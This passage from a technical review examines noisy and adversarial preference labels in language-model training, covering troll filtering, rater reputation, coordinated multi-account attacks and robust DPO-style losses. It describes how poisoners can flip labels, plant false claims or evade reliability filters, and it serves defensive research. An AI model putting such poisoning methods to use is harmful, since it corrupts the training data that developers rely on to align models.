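Against trolls who reversed most of their labels, the combined rule brought the error close to that of perfect removal. The per-user rule alone did worse because it discarded the trolls' correct labels and kept the wrong labels of any troll who stayed under the threshold. The combined rule caught 83% of the troll examples, compared with 68% for the per-example rule, but nearly half of its deletions were mistakes. This trade-off is good when half the users are trolls, but much worse when almost everyone is honest.

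Every removal rule made things worse when trolls submitted only unsafe text that was hard to recognise and marked all of it as safe. Ju and colleagues point out that the training data contained no correctly labelled examples of such text. The checking model therefore learned from half of its data that such text was safe, and its predictions tended to match the trolls' labels. The per-example rule caught only 12% of the troll examples, and 71% of the labels it deleted were honest. Judging users by their record doesn't help if the model that checks the record was trained on the same false labels.

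This doesn't fully explain the 38% error of the per-user rule, which removed 63% of the troll examples and no honest ones. Another possible cause is the validation data, which the researchers used to choose the filter's settings and decide when to stop training. It came from the same mixture of users, so scores based on it could also favor a model that accepted the trolls' labels.

SafetyMix was a small test, with about 20 users in each training set, but it shows that the best rule depends on how the trolls behave, which a developer doesn't know in advance.

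### Real users of BlenderBot 3

Ju and colleagues also studied conversations from BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to the American public in August 2022. Paid workers judged 31% of the human messages to be poor, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate. The soft rule found poor messages more accurately than the per-example rule did. However, the experiment covered only users' messages to the chatbot, not their ratings of its answers. In its report on the system, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), Meta said it planned to use user-based filtering on the data for continual learning.

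*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) tested the plan on 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. Removing users whose votes too often contradicted a cross-checking model raised the reward model's accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0%. Training instead on 22,928 labels from paid workers gave 88.8%, and adding the filtered votes to those labels raised this to 89.2%. The comparison favours the paid labels, because the test set was also labelled by annotators. Still, filtering users brought a much smaller gain than the benchmark results suggested.

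One reason may be that rude users often vote honestly. Xu and colleagues classed about a quarter of the conversations as adversarial because a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of the messages in each. In these conversations, paid workers approved of 81% of the responses that users liked and only 36% of those that users marked as off topic. In ordinary conversations, the figures were 92% and 39%. Ignoring everyone who insulted the chatbot would therefore discard useful feedback.

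### New accounts

A developer who carries reliability estimates from one update to the next gives each account a reputation. New accounts don't have one, and most accounts build one slowly. At Meta's rate of one heart per thousand messages, the average user would have to receive 10,000 messages to give ten hearts. Huang and colleagues found that the raters with extremely low reliability scores in MultiPref had mostly labelled very few pairs, so their scores were unstable.

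The usual statistical remedy is to start everyone near the average:

estimated accuracy = (correct labels + k × average accuracy) / (all labels + k)

If the average accuracy is 80% and k is 10, a user whose first two labels are both wrong gets an estimate of 67% instead of 0%, while a user with 20 correct labels out of 100 gets 25%. This protects honest beginners, but it also lets a banned troll open a new account and start with an average reputation.

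A patient attacker can also earn a good reputation before using it. As *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains, Dawid and Skene's method assumes that each rater's behaviour stays constant. Giving recent labels more weight makes a once-honest account lose its reputation sooner, but it also means that less of every rater's record counts.

### Many accounts and limits on each

The method also assumes that raters err independently once the true label is fixed. One person with several accounts breaks this assumption. If three accounts always vote together and two honest users rate the same pairs, the attacker wins the initial majority vote. The method then scores the three accounts as accurate and the honest users as inaccurate.

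Ilagan (2023), in *Learning to love diligent trolls*, found that a close relative of Dawid and Skene's method can sometimes work even when most users are trolls. He simulated 50 users who labelled 200 texts as safe or unsafe, with five users labelling each text. The method sorted the texts into two groups by the pattern of votes, and he assumed that the larger group was safe. When 90% of users were trolls who reversed 95% of their labels, the method still recovered the true labels with high accuracy. When 90% were trolls who mostly labelled at random, it failed because their votes contained almost no pattern.

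The success depended on knowing that most texts were safe. When the developer shuffles the order within each preference pair, "A is better" and "B is better" are equally common, so the developer can't tell from the votes alone which group of users is lying. A few questions with known answers could identify the liars, unless the trolls answer those honestly and lie only about their chosen subject. The method also needs five times as many labels as asking one user about each text.

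A developer can limit how many labels each account contributes without having to identify the liars. The attack with false claims about the invented "wag" took a few hundred interactions, which one account could supply if there were no limit. At ten labels per account, it would take dozens of accounts. The limit gives less protection if accounts are easy to open. Requiring a payment or a verified phone number makes them harder to open, but it also excludes some honest people.

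A limit on each account's total labels isn't enough for rare subjects. If a dataset contains 50 honest pairs about a small company, five accounts with ten labels each can match that number. The developer would need a separate limit for each subject, much as Meta held any one character to 3% of its data. Limits also discard labels from honest people who give a lot of feedback, some of whom may be the best raters. A gentler rule could let an account's total weight grow with the square root of its number of labels, so that 100 labels from one account count as much as one label from each of ten people.

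### Specialists and unusual users

A single reliability score hides differences between subjects. Suppose a doctor is right on 95% of medical pairs and 55% of programming pairs, and rates equal numbers of both. Overall accuracy is 75%, so the one-coin method treats each of the doctor's votes as evidence of 3 to 1. The correct odds are 19 to 1 on medicine and about 1.2 to 1 on programming. A separate score for each subject would fix this, but each score would be based on only part of an already short record.

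People with unusual opinions face a greater risk, because most methods measure reliability partly by agreement. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three such methods on two datasets in which earlier checks had identified the spammers. In one, 123 people had rated the safety of chatbot conversations, and 19 were spammers. In the other, 207 paid online workers had answered a survey about their work, and 40 were spammers.

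On the survey, no method classified people more accurately than removing nobody, which is right about 81% of the time. On the safety ratings, two methods beat removing nobody, and they did best when they removed only 2–4% of raters. Removing more than about 5% moved the average labels away from those of the genuine raters. Most spammers' labels looked like anyone else's, and the few spammers who stood out tended to give the same answer every time. Someone who always gives the most common answer agrees with many people, so a measure of agreement can rank that person above an honest dissenter. Fleisig and colleagues recommend adding other evidence, such as known-answer questions and the time a person spends on each task.

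A developer can also compare raters only with others who share their outlook. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) estimates a separate true label for each group of raters. In simulations where a fifth of the raters belonged to a minority, its estimates of raters' competence had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for a method that assumed one true label for everybody. The simulations matched NUTMEG's assumptions, including that everyone in a group shares the same opinions and that the developer knows who belongs to which group.

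### The privacy cost of a record

To judge people by their past ratings, a developer has to keep a record of those ratings for each person. Anthropic stores a rated conversation for up to five years, but before using the feedback it removes the link to the user's ID and, for commercial users, to the customer's ID as well. This protects users, but unless something else links a person's ratings, nobody can compare them later. HelpSteer2 has no rater IDs either, so Huang and colleagues had to use each label's position in the list as a stand-in for the person who gave it.

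Replacing the user's name with a random code would preserve the record, but the conversations may still reveal who the user is, and a long series of them reveals more than a single one. Asking several users to rate the same answer also raises a privacy problem because, as Ilagan notes, it may mean showing people parts of other users' conversations.

A developer could instead attach a reliability weight to each label and then delete the label's link to the account. The weight reveals little about the user. But if the account later turns out to belong to an attacker, the developer can no longer find and remove its earlier labels.

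## The case for keeping every example and changing the training

Developers can also weight examples by reliability instead of deleting them. A filter either keeps or removes each example, often on weak evidence, and the final model is never trained on what was removed. With a 50% cutoff, the filter deletes a label with a 49% chance of being right and keeps one with a 51% chance at full weight. Supporters of robust training would keep both labels and weight each roughly by how likely it is to be right.

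The methods differ in what the developer has to know or assume. The simplest assume a single flip rate, e, the probability that any given label is the reverse of what it should be. This rate has to be below one half.

### Label smoothing

Let L be the loss for a pair as labelled and L′ the loss for the same pair with its label reversed. Label smoothing mixes the two:

smoothed loss = (1 − e)L + eL′

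The ordinary loss keeps falling as the reward gap widens, so a model can always reduce it by fitting a wrong label more confidently. With e = 0.2, the smoothed loss is lowest when the model gives the recorded label a probability of 80%, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.39. Beyond that gap, the loss rises. Smoothing therefore limits how confidently the model fits any label, right or wrong.

Label smoothing doesn't undo the noise. If a fifth of the labels are flipped, the smoothed loss averages 0.68 times the loss for the true label plus 0.32 times the loss for its reverse. This is the same average loss as in ordinary training on data with 32% of its labels flipped.

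### Correcting for a known flip rate

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the reversed loss instead of adding it:

corrected loss = [(1 − e)L − eL′] / (1 − 2e)

Suppose L now stands for the loss on the true label. With probability 1 − e the label is unflipped and the formula applies as written. With probability e the label is flipped, so L and L′ change places. The average is:

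{(1 − e)[(1 − e)L − eL′] + e[(1 − e)L′ − eL]} / (1 − 2e)

The two L′ terms cancel, leaving [(1 − e)² − e²]L / (1 − 2e). Since (1 − e)² − e² equals 1 − 2e, the average equals L, the loss on clean data.

For a true reward gap of 2, L is 0.127 and L′ is 2.127. With e = 0.2, the corrected loss is −0.54 for an unflipped label and 2.79 for a flipped one. The expected corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.54) + 0.2 × 2.79, which equals the original 0.127 apart from rounding.

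The correction works only on average. At this gap, it raises the slope of the loss, and so the pull on the model, from 0.12 to 0.45 for an unflipped label and from 0.88 to 1.21 for a flipped one. The model still moves the right way because correct labels outnumber wrong ones. The net pull is 0.8 × 0.45 − 0.2 × 1.21, or about 0.12, the same as for a clean label. This depends on pairs sharing patterns, so that right and wrong labels pull against each other. If a model can memorise each pair separately, the labels no longer offset each other, and the corrected loss keeps pushing the model to memorise them because the pull of a label never falls below e/(1 − 2e), or one third in this example.

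Chowdhury and colleagues tested their method, robust DPO, by training GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI language model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A separate program scored the tone and supplied the true preferences, and the researchers flipped 40% of the labels in 10,000 pairs. Ordinary DPO reached an average score of 0.88, DPO with label smoothing 0.83 and robust DPO 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. Smoothing did help when they trained a reward model first, raising the score from 0.78 to 0.87, while the corrected loss reached 0.94. The test suited the correction because the flips were uniform, the researchers had left out close pairs, and training made only 1.6 passes through the data, which leaves little time for memorising.

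Results on other data are mixed. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared robust DPO with ordinary DPO on two language models and three datasets. With 40% of the labels flipped, robust DPO did better in all six combinations of model and dataset. With 20% flipped it did better in three, and with no added flips it did worse in all six. Robust DPO seems to have an advantage only when the labels are noisier than a developer would hope.

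### A confidence for each label

The method in *RE-PO* replaces the common flip rate with a separate estimate for each label. If p is the model's current probability for the recorded label and a is the rater's estimated accuracy, the probability that the label is right is:

w = pa / [pa + (1 − p)(1 − a)]

Training then uses the loss wL + (1 − w)L′, and the rater's estimated accuracy moves towards the average w of that rater's labels. These are essentially Dawid and Skene's two steps, with the language model replacing the other raters, so the method works even if only one person has rated each pair.

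Early in training, p is close to 0.5, so w is close to a. With an accuracy of 0.9, this amounts to label smoothing with e = 0.1. Later, if the model gives a label a probability of 5%, w falls to 0.32, and at 1% it falls to 0.08.

The paper proves that the estimates converge to each rater's true accuracy if the model is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match the true preferences. This condition assumes much of what training is supposed to achieve. The paper acknowledges that a badly misaligned starting model could give wrong labels high confidence.

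In the main experiment, the researchers treated all labels as coming from one rater because the data had no rater IDs. On AlpacaEval 2, the method raised the length-corrected win rate of a Mistral model trained with DPO from 28.5% to 35.5%, and that of a Llama model from 40.8% to 44.1%. Robust DPO scored 28.1% and 37.3%, below ordinary DPO on both models. The seven-point gain on Mistral is probably too optimistic, because it comes from the best settings the researchers tried. The seven alternatives they report gave win rates between 30.1% and 33.4%. On MultiPref, which has rater IDs, the gains were 3.0 points for Mistral and 4.4 for Llama.

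### A correction for each pair

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, assume that most labels are sound and a few are badly wrong. Their method, R3M, gives each pair its own correction, δ, and charges a price, λ, for using it:

loss = −log sigmoid(gap + δ) + λ|δ|

For a given gap, the best correction has a simple formula, so the method adds almost no computing:

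δ = max(log(1/λ − 1) − gap, 0)

With λ = 0.5, the logarithm is zero. A pair that the model ranks as labelled gets no correction. A pair with a gap of −2 gets a correction of 2, which lowers its pull on the model from 0.88 to 0.5, the same as if its gap were zero. For any λ, no pair's pull can exceed λ.

The researchers prove that the learned scores approach the true ones if the number of corrupted labels grows more slowly than the dataset. This condition holds for a group of attackers limited to 500 false labels, but not for careless raters, who get about the same share of labels wrong however many they provide. The proof also sets the penalty on corrections so high that it outweighs any reduction in loss they could bring. Every δ is then zero, so the guarantee applies equally to ordinary training with bounded scores and gives no reason to prefer R3M.

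The experiments are more favourable. On three simulated robots, R3M beat the ordinary loss in 26 of 27 combinations of task and noise, though the results often overlapped. The hardest test flipped the labels on about a quarter of the pairs, choosing those with the largest true differences. With R3M, one robot then earned 21% of what it could earn with the true reward, compared with 9% under the ordinary loss, so both methods largely failed.

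Bukharin and colleagues also compared R3M directly with removal. They trained Llama-2 7B on Anthropic-HH and on a set of summaries, and Claude 3 Sonnet compared the results with the starting model on 800 prompts. The filter trained a first DPO model, dropped pairs with low reward gaps and trained again, at twice the cost. The win rates were:

| Method | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 59.9% | 57.7% |
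| Filtering, then DPO | 55.1% | 62.6% |
| DPO with R3M | 64.1% | 62.1% |

Filtering and R3M worked equally well on summaries, but filtering hurt the dialogue model. R3M corrected 10.8% of the summary pairs and only 1.2% of the dialogue pairs, far below the published estimates of noise in Anthropic-HH. The share of pairs R3M corrects depends on the penalty λ, so it's a poor measure of how many labels are wrong.

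### When weighting becomes filtering

Liang and colleagues start from a loss that can be computed without knowing the flip rate. This loss, S = sigmoid(−gap), is the probability the model gives to the reverse of the label. For any pair, S and the loss with the label reversed add up to 1. If a share e of the labels is flipped, the average loss is therefore (1 − e)S + e(1 − S), or e + (1 − 2e)S. The noise shifts and shrinks the loss but doesn't move its lowest point, so the best model is the same for every e below one half.

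The drawback is that this loss pushes the model toward certainty about every preference. If 55% of people prefer the first response, the best model under S gives that preference a probability of 100%. Liang and colleagues therefore mix in some of the ordinary DPO loss, and α sets how many times more weight S gets. They used α = 14 and noted that the ordinary loss might protect minorities.

The methods differ most in how they treat a label that the model strongly contradicts. The formulas give the following pulls towards the recorded label, where a negative number means that training narrows the gap. Only comparisons within a row matter, because the developer can rescale a whole row by changing the training step size.

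| Loss | Gap +2 | Gap 0 | Gap −2 | Gap −6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Label smoothing (e = 0.2) | −0.08 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Robust DPO (e = 0.2) | 0.45 | 0.83 | 1.21 | 1.33 |
| Confidence weights (a = 0.9) | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| Correction per pair (λ = 0.5) | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mixed loss (α = 14) | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.26 |

With confidence weights, a label at a gap of −6 has almost no influence, so deleting it would change little. Keeping it means it can regain influence if the model's prediction changes. But the weight falls because the label contradicts the model's prediction, which is also why a reward-gap filter would remove it, so an honest minority preference loses influence too.

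Liang and colleagues prove a stronger version of this connection. Suppose training optimizes both the model and a weight between 0 and 1 for each pair, with the total weight fixed. Moving weight from a pair with a high loss to one with a low loss always reduces the total loss, so the best weights are all 0 or 1. With losses of 0.1, 0.6 and 2.1 and a total weight of 2, the best weights keep the first two pairs and drop the third. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) derives the same rule from statistics, by fitting the reward to the share 1 − e of the comparisons that the reward can explain best.

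In line with this result, the full ROPO method filters explicitly. It alternates between training with the mixed loss and dropping the 20% of pairs with the highest losses. For each dropped pair, the model writes new responses to the prompt, and the method builds a new pair with one of the original responses as the chosen response and one of the new ones as the rejected response. This keeps the prompt in the training data even when the original label was unreliable.

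In tests on Mistral with 40% of the labels flipped, ordinary DPO had a win rate of 82.7%. Changing the loss raised it to 86.3%, filtering then raised it to 88.1%, and adding new responses lowered it slightly to 87.7%. Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective part, but in these figures changing the loss raised the win rate about twice as much. With no added flips, changing the loss lowered the win rate from 90.6% to 89.2%.

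### How much noise ordinary training tolerates

A developer may not need a robust loss at all, given how much noise ordinary losses can tolerate. Under the two-cluster assumption, the bound that Im and Li proved for uniform flips is:

share of new pairs ranked wrongly ≤ c × exp(−dγ² / [5(2 + γ)])

Here c is a constant, d is the number of values in the model's internal representation of a prompt, and γ measures how closely the representations in each cluster point in the same direction. The bound holds if the clusters are far enough apart, training stops after a limited number of steps, and the flip rate stays below one half by a margin that shrinks as the data grows. For a Llama model, d is 4,096. With γ = 0.25, the exponential is about 10⁻¹⁰, but with γ = 0.05 it is 0.37 and the bound is very weak. Nearly the same bound holds when the noise shrinks every score gap.

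They tested the prediction by training language models on two sets of statements with up to half of the labels flipped. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average representations of positive and negative examples were 18.3 apart for one set and 5.1 apart for the other. Accuracy on the first set held until a larger share of labels was flipped. A smaller model, which separated both sets less well, was also less robust. Im and Li therefore suggest that developers measure this separation first and use a robust loss when the separation is poor. They did not test whether a robust loss would do better in that case.

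More noise always requires more data. Chowdhury and colleagues show that, for a simplified model, robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels as ordinary DPO needs on clean data. The corrected loss also becomes more erratic as e approaches one half, because its formula divides by 1 − 2e:

| Flip rate | Standard deviation of the corrected loss at a gap of 2 | Labels needed, relative to clean data |
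|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.75 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 1.3 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 2.3 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 4.9 | 25 times |
| 45% | 9.9 | 100 times |

Im and Li's analysis of ordinary losses contains the same factor, so the correction doesn't recover the information that the flips destroyed. At a flip rate of 45%, 1,000 labels contain only 100 more right answers than wrong ones, whatever loss the developer uses. The correction can, however, restore the size of the preferences. If 90% of people prefer a response and a fifth of the labels are flipped, 74% of the labels will favour it. Ordinary training learns 74%, so the ranking is right but the gap is too small, while the corrected loss learns 90%.

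### A limited number of hostile flips

An attacker can choose which labels to flip, so arguments that assume random errors no longer apply. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, assume only that the attacker flips at most K of N labels. They study a simplified form of DPO in which each response has a fixed list of features and training adjusts one weight per feature.

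In this model, the developer can calculate the effect of flipping a label in advance. At a gap of 2, a correct label pulls the gap up with a strength of 0.12 and a flipped one pulls it down with a strength of 0.88, a total change of 1. The total is the same at every gap, so flipping a label changes the gradient by β times the distance between the two responses' features, whichever response the label favours.

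Their first method, Trim-K, removes the K pairs with the largest possible effect, without trying to find the flipped labels. Soft-Trim-K keeps these pairs but gives the pair ranked r a weight of exp(−(K + 1 − r)/τ). With K = 48,000 and τ = 20,000, the top pair gets a weight of 0.09 and the pair ranked 24,000th gets 0.30. As τ approaches zero, so do the weights, and the method becomes Trim-K.

For any choice of at most K flips, Yang and colleagues prove that the average gradient under Trim-K differs from that of DPO on the full clean data by at most:

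bias from removing good pairs + Kδ / (N − K)

Here δ is the largest effect that flipping any one of the remaining pairs could have. If training stays in a bounded region where the loss curves enough, this also limits how far the final model can move. The guarantee fails if the attacker flips more than K labels, and setting K too high discards good data. The guarantee also doesn't show that trimming is better than ordinary DPO. If every flip had the same effect and K were 30% of N, flips could shift the gradient of ordinary DPO by at most 0.30 times that effect, while the limit for Trim-K would be at least 0.43 times that effect. Trimming is useful when a few pairs could do far more damage than the rest.

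The experiments used 160,000 pairs from a collection of Reddit answers, with 30% of the labels flipped. The researchers measured how far each model's choices diverged from those of a model trained on clean data. When the attacker flipped the pairs with the largest effects, the divergence was 0.155 for ordinary DPO, 0.064 for Soft-Trim-K and 0.018 for Trim-K. This was the best case for Trim-K, because the pairs it removed were exactly the ones the attacker had flipped. Against an attack that steered the model towards a chosen target, the researchers added a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Trim-K then reduced the divergence from 0.130 to 0.118, and Soft-Trim-K to 0.123. With smaller attacks, the defence could do more damage than it prevented.

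### An unknown and uneven flip rate

Chowdhury and colleagues assume a known flip rate in their proofs and suggest choosing it by cross-validation in practice. A wrong choice can do harm. If a share q of the labels favours a response, the corrected loss learns a preference of:

(q − e) / (1 − 2e)

Suppose 90% of people prefer the response and the developer sets e to 0.2. If the true flip rate is 30%, 66% of the labels favour the response and the model learns 77% instead of 90%. If the true rate is 10%, 82% of the labels favour it and the formula gives 103%. No gap corresponds to a probability above 100%, so training widens the gap without limit. When flips are rarer on easy subjects than on hard ones, a single value of e can cause both errors in the same dataset.

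Shared errors are worse. In the earlier example of length bias, only 38% of raters chose the short answer, although it was better. With e = 0.2, the corrected loss turns 38% into 30%, which moves the model further from the truth. Confidence weights don't help either, because the model learns the same bias. Robust training works only if the right answer is in the majority, at least among similar pairs, or if there is outside evidence about which labels are wrong.

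### Faults that are not in the label

Every loss above combines L and L′, so it can only set how strongly training favours one of the two responses over the other. If both give usable advice on killing birds, the best it can do is give the pair a weight near zero, which amounts to removing it. But the methods reduce a pair's weight when the model's prediction contradicts the label, and the prediction may agree with a label that prefers the better-written of two harmful answers.

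Poor responses can harm a model even when every preference label is right. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) shows this with film reviews. The researchers added low-quality text, generated by a GPT-2 that had not been trained for the task, to the supervised fine-tuning data used before DPO. They left the preference pairs unchanged. The resulting model earned lower rewards than one fine-tuned without the added text, until DPO had moved both far from their starting points. A robust loss applied to the preference pairs would have had no wrong labels to discount.

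## The case for keeping disagreement

Some researchers argue that many preference pairs have no single correct label, although most cleaning methods assume that every pair has one. People want different things from an answer, so a label that most raters would reject may still be right for the person who gave it. Deleting such labels makes everyone appear to agree. These researchers would keep the conflicting labels and train a model to predict how raters will split.

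*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the point with the year of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957 and formed Malaysia with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore in 1963. A rater who prefers an answer that gives 1963 has not necessarily made a mistake.

### Why raters disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets in which several people rated each pair of responses. In MultiPref, four people compared the responses in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored both responses in each of about 12,000 pairs, and the paper converted the score differences into preferences. It counted a pair as divided if raters disagreed about which response was better, unless every rater saw a tie or only a slight difference. By this count, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2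 pairs were divided, or about 31% overall.

The researchers then sorted a sample of divided pairs by cause. A pair could have more than one.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | The prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
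| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken content in a response | 14% | 24% |

In one unclear task, the user asks the model to pretend to be a database server. Of the two responses, one describes the server, and the other prints a command prompt and waits. The user could have wanted either.

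Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than rater error, but their evidence for ruling out rater error is weaker. The "errors" in the table are faults in the responses, and no category covers careless rating. If a rater clicked at random on a pair with one long and one short answer, the researchers could have attributed the resulting disagreement to length. The table shows that when raters disagreed about a pair, the responses usually gave them a sensible reason to, but it doesn't show that they disagreed for that reason.

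### Pairs with two good answers

Chua and colleagues attribute part of the problem to preference pairs, which make a rater pick a winner even when both responses are good. So they asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not, and to give a reason. Three people judged each prompt. On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each approved by two or more people. Training on a single winner would treat the other approved responses as rejected.

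The 79% is close to what chance would produce. The participants accepted 65% of all the responses, and the same number of approvals given at random would have left about 80% of prompts with two or more responses that had majority support. The written reasons are better evidence. One prompt concerned the use of Malay in a private company. All three participants accepted a pragmatic answer about corporate practice, and two of them also accepted one about the tension between national identity and business communication. Those two may still have preferred one answer to the other, so the study is more useful for understanding what "rejected" means than for estimating how often people disagree.

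### Removing the minority from a 70/30 split

Suppose 100 users compare responses A and B, and 70 prefer A. The Bradley-Terry model fits these labels with a score gap of ln(70/30) = 0.85, which corresponds to a 70% chance that a user prefers A.

Suppose a committee of outside judges prefers A, and the developer deletes the 30 labels that contradict it. The remaining labels all agree, so only regularisation, such as a penalty on large gaps, keeps the fitted gap from growing without limit. If the developer adds 0.005 × gap² to the average loss, the fitted gap is 3.4 and the model gives A a probability of 97%. With a penalty one tenth as large, the gap is 5.2 and the probability is 99.5%. The same penalties hardly affect the model trained on all 100 labels. Confident learning with the earlier threshold of 0.72 would narrowly keep the minority labels, because an accurate model gives A a probability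 of 0.70.

An inflated gap matters when preferences compete. Suppose A and B differ only in that A is shorter, and getting a fact right is worth two points. With the original gap of 0.85, a long correct answer beats a short wrong one by 1.15 points, but with a gap of 3.4, the short wrong answer wins by 1.4.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, observed similar inflation in trained models. They trained one Bradley-Terry model on the share of raters who chose each response and another on the majority's choice alone, and the majority labels produced larger gaps. On a test built from people's preferences, the model trained on MultiPref majorities had a Brier score of 0.295, and the model trained on vote shares had a score of 0.236. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual choice, so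 always predicting 50% would score 0.25. However, the majority-trained model was more accurate on RewardBench, another standard test of reward models (75.9% versus 71.7%). When the training data came from HelpSteer3, another dataset with several raters per pair, the vote-share model was more accurate on both tests.

Keeping the minority's labels doesn't ensure that the trained chatbot will give the answers the minority prefers. If A and B start out equally likely and β is 0.1, a common setting, DPO reproduces the correct gap of 0.85 by making A (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800, times as likely as B. The chatbot then almost never writes B, although 30% of users prefer it. To serve those users, the developer has to use the split in some further way.

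### How reward models treat divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models give two responses similar scores when raters disagree about which is better, as they ideally should. They trained one model to predict each HelpSteer2 response's combined rater score, on a scale from 1 to 5. The model's scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when no rater opposed the majority's choice and 0.86 when most raters called the pair a tie. When raters strongly preferred opposite responses, the average gap was 1.34, closer to the gap for agreement than to the gap for ties. Training on every rater's label instead of a combined one didn't solve the problem.

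Language models used as judges behaved similarly. The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner in 74% of MultiPref pairs where annotators were divided and in 73% of pairs with strong agreement. When one response complied with a doubtful request and the other refused, the judge chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18% of the time. A filter built on such a judge would mostly delete the labels of people who preferred the refusal.

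### Predicting a range of opinions

Zhang and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts the average and standard deviation of the scores people would give each response. A rater's label then depends on the difference between the scores of the two responses. A difference of less than half a point is a tie, up to 1.5 points is a slight preference, and anything larger is a strong one.

In a hypothetical pair, A's average score is 0.3 points higher than B's. If both standard deviations are 1 and the scores are independent, the model predicts that 20% of people strongly prefer A, 10% strongly prefer B and 27% see a tie. If both standard deviations are 0.3, almost nobody has a strong preference and 65% see a tie. An ordinary reward model with the same averages would treat the two cases alike.

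The new models predicted the preferred response about as accurately as ordinary ones. When given one pair that strongly divided raters and one they agreed on, the new models identified the divided pair 58% to 65% of the time, while the ordinary models did slightly worse than guessing. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing strongly divided pairs from training or handling them separately. A developer could, for example, train the chatbot to ask what the user means when a prompt is unclear. Zhang and colleagues also recommend leaving divisive prompts out of general benchmarks, where a judge may penalise a reasonable refusal or request for clarification.

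Comparisons alone don't determine both the average and the standard deviation of people's scores for a response. Fang and colleagues prove that doubling every average and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. They therefore also have each response judged on its own against a low and a high standard of quality. Suppose 84% of people would score a response above 2 points and 16% would score it above 4. On a normal curve, these thresholds lie one standard deviation below and above the average, so the average is 3 and the standard deviation is 1.

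With MultiPref as training data, this raised accuracy on RewardBench from 73% to between 78% and 82%. But the extra judgements came from another reward model or from language models, so part of the gain may reflect those models' preferences.

Raters' opinions may also form two clusters, which a single average and standard deviation cannot show. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) found separate clusters in 28% of cases when they examined repeated HelpSteer2 ratings of helpfulness. Their model starts from a random number and refines it step by step into a possible score for the response. Repeating this 32 times gives a set of scores whose distribution can take any shape. For helpfulness, the predicted scores were closer to people's ratings than those from a baseline that gave every response the same overall distribution. For correctness, the model beat that baseline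 on only one of three measures. It also predicted several clusters for 63% of responses with both high and low helpfulness ratings, but also for 38% of those on which raters differed by at most one point.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes training several reward models, each with a consistent point of view. In the 70/30 example, seven out of ten equally weighted models should prefer A. The developer trains a chatbot on each reward model and can then show users several answers, let them choose a chatbot, or pick one at random for each request. The paper proves that a small set of models can approximately match the split among raters, however many raters there are, but running several chatbots still costs more than running one.

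### Errors and abuse among the dissenters

Keeping every dissenting label also keeps some mistakes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some labels express a stable preference, some a weak one and some no preference at all. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), which supports keeping minority labels, studied posts that raters labelled as hateful or offensive, and concedes that one person's misreading could explain a two-to-one split. If three raters each independently misread 5% of posts, about 14% of the posts will have at least one wrong label.

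Wang and colleagues, who built the diffusion model, found that raters differed by at least two points on a five-level scale for 42% of responses when judging correctness and 43% when judging helpfulness. Taste explains disagreement about helpfulness better than disagreement about facts, so some of the raters judging correctness had probably missed errors or seen errors that weren't there.

Abuse can also look like a minority opinion. If 5% of accounts vote for insecure code, a model that accurately predicts opinion will learn that 5% of users prefer it. Halpern and colleagues offer a partial remedy. They prove that a developer can discard reward models that disagree unusually often with the others and still match the raters' overall split fairly well. But this rule could also discard the views of a small, honest group.

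### Asking raters to check their own reasons

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VARIERR NLI*, designed a way to separate error from valid disagreement. Their raters read a short passage and a statement, and decided whether the passage supports the statement, contradicts it or does neither. The method has two rounds:

1. Four trained annotators label 500 items and write a one-sentence explanation for every label they choose.
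2. At least a month later, the same four see all the explanations without names, including their own, and judge whether each makes sense for its label.

A label counts as an error if everyone who gave it now rejects their own explanation for it. Otherwise it stays, so an item can keep more than one label.

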